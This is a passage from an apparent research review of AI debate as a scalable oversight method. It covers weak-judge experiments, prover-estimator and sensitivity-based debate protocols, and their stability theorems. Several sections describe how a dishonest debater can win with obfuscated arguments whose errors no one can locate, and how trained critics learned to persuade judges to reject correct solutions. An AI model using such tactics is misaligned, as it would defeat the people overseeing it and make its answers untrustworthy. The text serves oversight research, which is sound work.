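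The judges' success also depended on having a fairly honest critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. That would be a bad policy with a critic trained to win, like the critics that attacked correct solutions in the training experiments. The study shows that a weak judge can make good use of a competent critic, but it doesn't test whether the judge would cope with a deceptive one.

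### One criticism was enough

Rebuttals brought no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response did about as well as judges who saw the whole debate, and their verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

For labelling solutions, Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that needs less computation, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and a third judges. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training, because the models they tested had only followed instructions to debate, and trained debaters could learn to use later rounds better.

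### Judges far below the debaters

Another test, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to debate. It used expert-level questions and judges much weaker than the debaters.

Two different models answered multiple-choice questions, and the debates used the 620 questions on which they disagreed and exactly one was right. Each debater therefore defended an answer it had reached by itself. This makes the test harder than assigning wrong answers at random, because a strong model had already chosen each wrong answer. It is also closer to real supervision, where the most worrying mistakes are those that capable systems make on their own.

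The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only about 20% of these questions correctly without help. The table shows average accuracy across both judges, two pairs of debaters and three sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two models' answers at random | 50.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
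| Always trust the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

On average, judgments after debate were no more accurate than a coin toss, and less accurate than when both models explained themselves separately. Accuracy after debate ranged from 33% to 69% and was below 50% in every test that used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of especially difficult questions.

In the collaborative discussion, the two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may switch to the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then almost always accepted their shared answer, so it contributed very little. It was slightly less accurate than if it had always trusted the better model, though a real overseer might not know which model is better.

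Debate did better relative to collaboration when judges were more capable. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for one pair of debaters and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Collaboration led by about 6 points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about 3 to 4 points with the others. This fits the poor results for Gemma 7B in 2024 and for the smallest model judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment on mistaken beliefs.

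With collaboration, a weak judge does not have to settle a difficult argument, but the method relies on the models to look for the truth together. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow the instruction to do so, and acknowledge that their method is as vulnerable as debate to a fundamentally dishonest model.

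## 2025 to 2026: protocols that require stable arguments

When a debate expands only the disputed step, nobody has to write out the whole argument, but Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose error neither debater can find. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this but requires somebody to write out every step. In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol that avoids writing out every step and is meant to resist obfuscation. A shorter account, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), drew a long discussion with Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in 2019.

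### Bob estimates, Alice objects

In this protocol, Bob only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, whereas earlier protocols required him to point to the false step. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which sub-claims are true.
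3. Bob gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. An estimate can depend on how the earlier sub-claims turn out.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the sub-claim Alice picked.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person decides whether the remaining claim is true.

After each split, the protocol checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one. It draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim, using the new estimates as probabilities, then applies the rule. Alice's reward for the round is the stake × s × (m − p), where p is Bob's earlier estimate for the claim and m is 1 if the draws make the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of s is 1 if Alice said the earlier estimate was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

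Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 30%, but when the truth of its parts is drawn at random using his estimates for them, the claim is true 80% of the time. Alice gains 0.5 times the stake on average if she said that 30% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake grows by a fixed factor every round, and in the last round a person's verdict replaces the draws.

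Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. When Bob's opening estimates are accurate, she can earn this reward regularly only by answering correctly.

### An error that neither can find

In the factoring example from 2020, Alice claims that a huge number has no factors, although a fast test has shown both debaters that it does. She can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim of each range that it contains no factor, so that exactly one of the ten claims is false. In the older kind of debate, Bob has to guess which one, and if Alice does this for three rounds, he finds the false claim only once in 1,000 debates.

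In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns a probability of 0% to the original claim and 90% to each of the ten sub-claims. His estimates can depend on each other, so he can also state that exactly one of the ten is false, which makes his probabilities consistent.

Alice now has to find fault with these estimates. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake when the range contains the factor, so on average she gains nothing. If she splits the range into ten again, Bob can give each part 99%. She then gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which again averages zero. To do better, she would need information about the factor's location that Bob's estimates leave out.

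In most arguments the error isn't hidden this evenly, and Alice may partly know where it is. The proof handles this by showing that for any fixed strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. To construct him, the proof starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's abilities can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference, and repeats this until no such test works. This takes few enough adjustments that the final Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice.

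However, nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Computation also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims, because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. Each claim can therefore be split into only a limited number of parts.

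A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models, and that letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context should stop her from hiding things. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects that Bob won't be able to defend against some arguments.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

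The protocol is sound in the sense that Bob can keep Alice's average reward low if she often answers wrongly. He can limit it to at most a small fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error that he can shrink with more computing power. The protocol is complete in the sense that an honest Alice can earn about that fixed amount whatever Bob does, as long as she can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable.

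Stability means that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't cause a large error in the probability of the conclusion. An argument with ten steps that all have to be true isn't very stable. Suppose Alice makes such an argument honestly, and every step is correct. A dishonest Bob can assign 0% to the conclusion and 90% to each step, and claim that exactly one step is false. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the conclusion but by only 10 about each step, and his probabilities are consistent with each other.

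An honest Bob gave exactly the same numbers in the factoring example. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives Alice little or no reward in either. This is why only completeness depends on stability. Without a stable argument, Alice can fail to earn the reward for a correct answer, but she still can't gain from a wrong one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

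If the argument is stable, the rising stakes make lying unprofitable for Bob. Suppose the correct answer is yes, Alice says yes, and errors in her sub-claims can grow at most fourfold in the conclusion. Bob lies by giving yes a probability of 20%, which is 80 points too low. The debate has one split followed by a human verdict, and the stake quadruples at each stage. The table shows Alice's average gain or loss compared with facing an honest Bob.

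| Stage | Stake | Bob is honest about the sub-claims | Bob makes the sub-claims fit his lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening estimate | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Do the estimates fit together? | 4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| Human verdict | 16 | 0 | At least +3.2 |
| Total | | +2.4 | At least +2.4 |

If Bob is honest about the sub-claims, his estimates contradict his opening estimate. If he adjusts them to match it, at least one must be 20 points off, because errors can grow only fourfold. Alice picks that one, and the human confirms that she is right. In a longer debate Bob could delay this for more rounds, but the stakes would keep rising.

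Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example from code review, in which a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Bob can give low probabilities to claims that parts of the function work, and Alice can't show that his estimates are unreasonable. To win, she would have to supply enough reliable tests that the code probably works even if Bob has some doubt about each test.

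The paper also points out that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, because her reward would stay below a known level if the models couldn't find stable arguments or couldn't answer their own sub-claims.

### Finding arguments that are stable

When scientists combine the results of many studies, they already check for something like stability by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The team argues that people should distrust an argument based on imprecise human judgements if its conclusion depends on getting each of them exactly right.

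A stable argument provably exists whenever every human judgement in the original argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. The proof replaces each judgement with a majority vote over its evidence. If 101 independent pieces of evidence each point the right way two thirds of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If all 101 repeat one newspaper story that is right two thirds of the time, the majority is no more reliable than the story.

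Somebody therefore has to know whether the evidence is independent, and asking people more questions of the same kind can't establish this. The team calls this requirement a limitation of the paper. A judge may be able to assess each of three reports of the same event without knowing whether all three came from the same source.

Errors that most people share cause a similar problem. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias could produce wrong answers even if people examined every branch of the argument. Debate is a faster way to get the result of that examination, so it can produce the same wrong answers. He was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

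Irving lists two conditions that an argument must meet besides stability: it has to be compact, and Alice has to know the answers to her own sub-claims. Without the second condition, some mathematical tricks could add plenty of independent evidence to any problem, but Alice would have no way to work out the answers that make up that evidence.

### The mistake in the first theorem

The main theorem in the June 2025 preprint was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and fixed it, and they joined the original three authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

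The problem was that the original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, Bob's estimates for each sub-claim given how the earlier ones turned out. It considered only cases in which every estimate was close to the truth, whatever had happened earlier. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each sub-claim is true.

A majority vote illustrates the difference. Suppose Alice honestly offers 99 true sub-claims for a conclusion that holds if most of them are true. Bob wants to make the conclusion look doubtful while keeping his estimate for each sub-claim within 10 percentage points of the truth. If all his conditional estimates must be at least 90%, sampling from them will almost never make most of the sub-claims false, so the argument looks extremely stable.

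But Bob can link his errors. He can say there is a 20% chance that 50 of the 99 sub-claims, chosen at random, are all false, and that otherwise all 99 are true. Each sub-claim still has an overall probability of about 90%, but the majority now fails 20% of the time, so the error in the conclusion is twice the error in each part. The original definition doesn't cover this strategy, because once a few sub-claims turn out false, Bob's estimates for others are far from the truth.

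Under the corrected definition, an argument has stability ρ if an error of at most δ in each sub-claim's overall probability causes an error of at most ρδ in the conclusion. In this example, ρ is about 2. The preprint's main theorem required errors to shrink by at least half from the sub-claims to the conclusion. The corrected proof allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level and raises the stakes by the same factor to compensate.

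The repaired theorem still guarantees both soundness and completeness, and it requires stability only for completeness. But the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks as ρ increases or the debate gets longer. With d splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed only about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the final round's stake, which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three splits.

### A debater who can reject fragile arguments

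In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In this protocol, Bob no longer estimates probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her answer into sub-claims and says which are true. Together they must support her answer under the agreed rule, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
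4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with higher chances for those that matter more, and they debate it in the same way.
5. After d rounds, a person decides whether Alice is right about the remaining sub-claim.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions a checker has to ask. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses weights with the smallest possible sum. That sum is the sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

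Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has written a social science paper. Alice claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept her claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each sub-claim is about one of those published papers.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If she is wrong about the conclusion, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the ones she counted as supporting it. Bob can pick one of those at random and has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. The sensitivity is 4. (With exactly 99 papers it is slightly lower. Bob gives each of the 66 supporting papers a weight of 1/17, because 17 errors would overturn the majority, and the weights add up to about 3.9.)

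If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one error overturns the majority. Each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. If the rule instead required all 99 papers to support the assumption, the sensitivity would be 99.

If Alice's original answer is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round. After d rounds, his chance of reaching a falsehood is at least 1 in ρᵈ. The table shows this for three-round debates that use the same kind of argument in every round.

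| Alice's argument | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of catching a false answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and the majority decides | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 papers have to support the claim | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

A full tree with 99 sub-claims at each of three levels has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. When every sub-claim has to be true, debate is therefore no better than picking one of those bottom claims at random. With a sensitivity of 4, about 190 debates are enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. Alice has to answer about 56,000 sub-claims over those debates, far fewer than 970,299. The advantage grows with depth, and after six rounds the comparison is between 4⁶ = 4,096 and 99⁶, about 941 billion.

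### What the October protocol improves

The guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions, so Bob may be unable to expose a wrong answer to a particular question. In the October protocol, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching Alice on each question she answers wrongly.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and Bob follows the same procedure against every opponent. But in prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof constructs it only after she has fixed hers. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Training toward this equilibrium would mean updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect the dominant strategies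 to be much easier to train.

Bob also no longer has to know as much as Alice. He needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which of them are true. The guarantee against false answers therefore holds even if Alice is far more capable than Bob, the case Irving had said prover-estimator debate couldn't handle. The guarantee still requires the judge to be right about the final sub-claim.

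That requirement is demanding because the protocol relies on rare events. In the example with sensitivity 4 and three rounds, a dishonest Alice may lose only one debate in 64. If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that Alice was wrong. But if the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice in 2% of debates, she has about a 98% chance of losing at least one of 190. Developers would then have to compare loss rates instead of relying on any one verdict, or have several people judge each final sub-claim.

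### A limit on how much better debate can get

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than the October protocol on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the honest side needs a number of human answers at least proportional to ρᵈ for the argument to be judged reliably, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 58 answers. The October protocol uses about 190, roughly three times the minimum.

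The proof compares two worlds in which people answer a few questions differently, and those differences overturn the conclusion. Alice behaves the same way in both, so the honest side can't tell which world it is in unless it happens to ask one of those questions. Li and colleagues show that the differences can be placed so that asking m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of finding one. This holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole argument.

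Doubly-efficient debate does not beat this limit. The judge has to ask a person only one question, but Bob first has to predict human answers throughout the argument to find Alice's error, and the proof's count includes those predictions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that theorists will have to stop treating human judgement as a black box to make further progress. The single-prover method for PSPACE shows how much a judge can gain from knowing the exact code of a computation. But nobody can read the code of human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods would work there. They hope that a weaker assumption about how people judge might help. They also suggest that a protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

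### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate, but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts. Barnes also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading and expected the team to change it. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The corrected 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract claims only that the method mitigates the problem.

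When another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked for the reasons, Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, which means getting the judge to accept honest arguments. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it would then also reject the honest arguments that look the same.

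Barnes hopes for a protocol that accepts an argument, even a long and unstable one, if the debaters would be able to find any error in it. In the debate about factoring, Bob's proof that the fast test works and Alice's list of ranges both fail if a single step is false. But mathematicians understand the ideas behind the proof and can quickly tell whether one of its lemmas is wrong, whereas nobody can tell which range contains a factor. Prover-estimator debate and the October protocol don't distinguish between these two kinds of argument.

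Irving was agreeing with Barnes's first comment, which made the general point; the remark about the original examples came later. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already conceded much of that point in the post, where they wrote that they offered one route to stability and had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

The objection would matter less if stable arguments were easy to find. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics trials had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it plausible that the 2020 method for building obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

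But Barnes thought there were clear exceptions, and cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. An AI system might learn a language from a huge amount of text, with no dictionary or translated examples. It could then translate a sentence correctly without having any short argument for the translation, because the evidence is spread across all the text it learned from.

I think Barnes is right that the new protocols leave the original problem open. They show how to reject obfuscated arguments without locating the error, which earlier recursive debates couldn't do. They also replace a vague worry about long arguments with a number that researchers can calculate. But proofs, computer programs and many legal arguments depend on every step being right, and these are among the things people would most like help checking.

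### Whether models could learn to play

The theorems about both protocols concern which strategies exist. Lechner and colleagues argued in November 2026 that "learning should be at the centre of any investigation into scalable oversight".

Lechner and colleagues argue that if an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems that complexity theorists study. When a system does seem to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. The theory of debate usually assumes instead that AI systems have more computing power than people. They conclude that a theory of supervision should explain how a model learns the right answers as well as how a judge could check them.

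They also show that a reasonable-looking goal for the debaters can prevent learning. In one example, two debaters repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. If it picks the decisive argument, the judge finds the right answer whatever the responder says; otherwise, the judge accepts the responder's opinion. At first, neither debater knows the right answer or which argument is decisive.

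Suppose the responder tries to minimize its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer is always right and uses the decisive argument, so the responder loses every round whatever it does. By this measure, all its strategies are equally good, including agreeing with everything the proposer says. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the responder always agrees, the proposer then wins and has no reason to change, so it repeats the mistake every round. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces at least 250 mistakes on average.

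Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided, known as regret. A responder that minimizes regret contradicts the proposer every time. The proposer then loses until it finds the right answer and the decisive argument, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. However, the failure depends on the responder planning for the worst case. A responder trained on the results of actual debates would lose every round if it agreed, so it would have an incentive to try something else.

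The October protocol avoids part of this problem because Bob's strategy is a fixed calculation that he doesn't need to learn. Alice still has to learn to give correct answers and find stable arguments for them, and the rewards may give her little guidance. In the example with sensitivity 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice wins every debate and a dishonest one can win up to 63 out of 64, so training would have to detect a difference of less than two percentage points. Prover-estimator debate also needs a suitable Bob, and the proof that he exists gives no practical way to train him.

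### No experiments yet

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with either protocol by early December 2026. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that following their rules exactly might be too restrictive for real training. They suggested keeping the main features, such as giving the two debaters different jobs and asking for explicit probabilities. Researchers could get the probabilities by asking a model the same question many times or by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The training experiments of 2026 gave the debaters different jobs, but the critics didn't estimate the probabilities of sub-claims, and nobody scored them on whether their estimates were consistent with each other.

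An experiment would also need questions on which debaters could make obfuscated arguments. Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect such arguments, and wanted new sets of questions designed to look for them. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

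Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained human judges who think hard about each debate, and a demanding standard of success, such as finding the right answer very reliably. Most later studies have instead tested whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. That takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving had recently made the same point to Pfau.

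## Which results were predicted, and which were explained afterwards

Irving and colleagues published their hopes and worries about debate in May 2018, before nearly all the evidence existed, so it is fairly easy to see which later results somebody had expected. The table also shows what researchers changed after each result, and whether the change led to a claim that an experiment could contradict.

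| Subject | On record beforehand | What happened | What researchers changed | New testable claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing power | An admitted simplification (2018) | Liars used arguments whose error nobody could find (2019) | Narrower scope, then new protocols | Yes, about how often a lie gets caught. Nobody has tested it |
| Random computations | An open problem (2018) | A proof solved it, at a cost that grows with sensitivity to small errors (2023) | The debaters produce the random numbers together | No |
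| Combining evidence | A doubt that debate can do it in general (2018) | Proofs covered stable arguments (2025 and 2026) | Alice has to find a stable argument | Yes. Nobody has tested it |
| No benefit for readers | A general hope that debate helps judges | Arguments added nothing to quotations (2022) | Rebuttals, then hidden stories and longer debates | Yes. Rebuttals failed their test |
| Debate beats consultancy | The claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute (2018) | A ten-point lead (2023) | Nothing | Yes, about more skilful debaters |
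| Persuasive debaters | The 2018 hope, and a weak trend in 2023 | Judges became more accurate (2024) | Word limits for critics (2026) | The prediction came first |
| Judges who see the evidence | No forecast | Smaller and mixed effects (from 2024) | A condition on critic and judge (2026) | Yes. Nobody has tested it on new pairings |

The clearest forecast for an experiment with human judges comes from *Confirmation bias*, for which Recchia and colleagues registered the prediction that reading arguments for both answers would make people more accurate. The gain, from 69% to 73%, wasn't significant. Roger's forecasts about open consultancy are just as explicit, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle them. Most other expectations in this literature are hopes from 2018 or suggestions at the end of an earlier paper.

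### Computing power

The 2018 paper's closing list of future work begins with better theory, because the existing theory gave debaters unlimited computing power and assumed that judges never make mistakes. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the activity inside the other's network, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Obfuscated arguments depend on that difference between discovering and refuting, since Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't show where.

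The weak assumption and the distinction between noticing a lie and refuting it were both on record, but nobody combined them to predict that ordinary debaters would run into trouble. Irving, who has since co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem was "found first in empirics", although a theoretical model of it is easy to write down. If he is right about the model, theorists could have predicted the problem before the experiments found it.

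Obfuscated arguments don't count as evidence for the later protocols, because the researchers designed those protocols to cope with them. But the protocols have other consequences that a training run could contradict. Li and colleagues' formula gives a minimum rate at which Bob should catch a false answer, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an upper limit on the average reward that Alice can earn if she often answers wrongly, whether or not her arguments are stable. A result outside either limit would mean that real models or judges don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

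### Chance, and evidence that has to be combined

Random computations are the theorists' most straightforward success. In 2018 Irving and colleagues explained how Alice could cheat by choosing the chance events herself, and considered two partial remedies. Bob could look for a measurement that drifts implausibly, but there may not be one. He could also produce a second, equally plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do that to discredit a good run. Five years later Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a better method. The computation it requires grows with the square of the procedure's sensitivity, so it still requires a lot for chaotic processes, which Irving and colleagues had said were hard for real systems to learn.

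This success doesn't show how people or models will behave, but it meets the standard Lakatos applied to Carnap, because the theorists solved the problem they started with rather than one they created along the way.

In 2018, the best examples for debate were exact problems, such as counting primes or finding the one bad lemma in a proof. Questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence together were a worry. Even finding the average of a large data set would take many rounds, because the debaters would have to split the data into smaller and smaller sets and describe them in a way the judge could follow.

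By 2026, the order of which arguments best suit debate had almost reversed, and nothing in the 2018 paper suggested this. When debaters have limited computing power, the new protocols work well for a conclusion that rests on many independent studies and worst for a proof in which every line has to hold.

Requiring stability is also like restricting Euler's formula to polyhedra without holes. It removes the counterexamples, but it also excludes some good cases, such as long proofs whose errors a mathematician would spot quickly. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the original definition of stability "pretty strong" because it excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected theorem covers arguments in which errors grow, but the reward for honesty then shrinks.

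Barnes also pointed out that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how fast the judge gets evidence about who is lying. In the October protocol, an argument with a sensitivity of 4 that takes three rounds guarantees Bob a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, while a less stable argument with a sensitivity of 8 that takes one round guarantees him a 1 in 8 chance.

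Researchers could still test a consequence of the restriction by running two sets of debates with equally many sub-claims. In one set, the answer would depend on whether a majority of the sub-claims are true, and in the other, on whether all of them are. If dishonest debaters did equally well in both, sensitivity would not be what makes arguments hard to judge in practice.

### The reading tests

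Parrish and colleagues suggested that the lack of rebuttals explained their first null result. They then tested that explanation, as Popper recommended, and got a second null result, which they reported in the title of their next paper.

Michael and colleagues came up with their explanations for their better result in 2023 after they had seen it. One explanation was that judges who couldn't read the story had to pay attention to the debate. If that is right, debate should help less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern eight months later, with other questions and other models. Nobody had used their results to construct the explanation, so those results are evidence for it.

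These results don't count for very much. The tasks with visible evidence were mostly about logic, mathematics and science, and the tasks with hidden evidence were about reading, so the subject may explain the difference in results. The successful prediction is about a limit of debate, which is useful to know but doesn't support using it.

Khan and colleagues also replicated debate's ten-point lead over consultancy from 2023. They used the same reading test with language models arguing and people judging, and debate led 88% to 78%. One would expect this lead if the 2018 claim about refuting lies were true, but also if hearing both sides were better than hearing one side that may be lying. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, most of debate's lead disappeared when the judge heard two consultants who never answered each other, so the lead is weak evidence that refutation is what helps.

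### Persuasiveness

The best empirical prediction is that judges become more accurate as debaters become better at winning. Irving and colleagues hoped for this in 2018. The 2023 experiment suggested it, but the differences were too small to be significant, and the researchers said they expected this trend. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found it when they selected more persuasive arguments, and Arnesen and colleagues found it when they trained the debaters. Michael, who worked on two of these studies, called such results "exactly what we want to see".

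The prediction came true, apparently because better debaters supplied better quotations. In the theorems, debaters instead show the judge a false step. The result may therefore not extend to the many hard questions that have no passage to quote.

Harder training may also reverse the trend. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. A debater trained against a fixed judge could pick up bad habits in the same way, and in 2026 the critics trained by Wells and colleagues did learn to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

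Kenton and colleagues avoided much of this in 2026 by limiting critics to 150 words. The 2018 paper had already recommended short statements as a defence against manipulation, though the failure it described was a little different, with a very capable system taking control of a person's mind.

### Judges who can see everything

Irving and colleagues proposed hiding evidence from the judge, but didn't predict what would happen once researchers stopped hiding it. So the mixed results of 2024 don't contradict a prediction, but they make the earlier successes less informative about the case debate is meant for.

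Michael said in October 2024 that Google DeepMind "didn't get positive results for debate" on tasks of this kind. The published figures are somewhat better than that suggests, since debate beat consultancy on these tasks and one of the four judges did better with debate than alone. Michael explained that models weren't very good at debating or judging yet, and that debate would probably need as much investment as developers put into RLHF. That may be true, but supporters can explain any disappointing result this way until somebody makes the investment.

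Elasky and colleagues' explanation is easier to test. After seeing their results, they settled on the idea that debate needs a critic who outperforms the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims. Anyone with an answer key can measure a new critic and a new judge separately, predict whether debate will help, and then run the debates. One task to try this on is detecting sabotaged AI research, where *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from debate over a judge working alone.

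### Extra rounds that made no difference

The 2018 theorem is about what additional statements make possible. Yet when experimenters varied the length of debates, it rarely mattered.

| Experiment | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Six revealed pixels and four | Honest player won 88.9% and 85.2% |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | After and before rebuttals | 72.2% and 72.8% right |
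| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Six rounds and one or two | No gain for the strongest judge, a loss for weaker ones |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds and one | No significant difference |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Two turns and one | Equally accurate |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | The whole debate and the first criticism alone | About equally accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | With and without a reply from the proposer | No difference for the standard judge, a gain for a weakened one |

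The digit game is the only experiment in which results clearly improved as debates got longer, but each turn also revealed another pixel. The judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels rose by eleven points when it saw six pixels instead of four, so the extra evidence could explain the whole gain.

These results are compatible with the theorem, which implies that longer debates can settle harder kinds of problem, not that they are better on every problem. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough, because Bob can win by naming a better place than Alice's unless she has named the best. Many of the questions in the experiments may also need only a short debate, since one quotation can show what the aliens wanted and one input can show that a program crashes.

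A question that needs a deep debate would give a very different curve, with accuracy staying near 50% for almost the whole debate and then jumping. Suppose the debaters disagree about the number of primes below 10²⁴ and the judge can test only one number at a time. After halving the range forty times, they would still disagree about roughly a trillion numbers, and the judge could only guess who was right. After about eighty halvings, the judge would know who was lying. Researchers could build questions of intermediate depth and look for the jump. If it didn't appear with capable debaters, they would have found a real problem. None of the experiments in the table used questions with a known depth.

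The flat results can also be read as a sign that debates stop helping the judge too early. The 2018 paper says that debates should be reasonably short and that further argument should stop changing the judge's mind, but if accuracy levels off because the debate has settled the question, it should do so near the best the judge could reach. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge scored 76% after debates and 92.5% when it could read the story. The debates left out information that would have helped, and additional rounds didn't bring it out.

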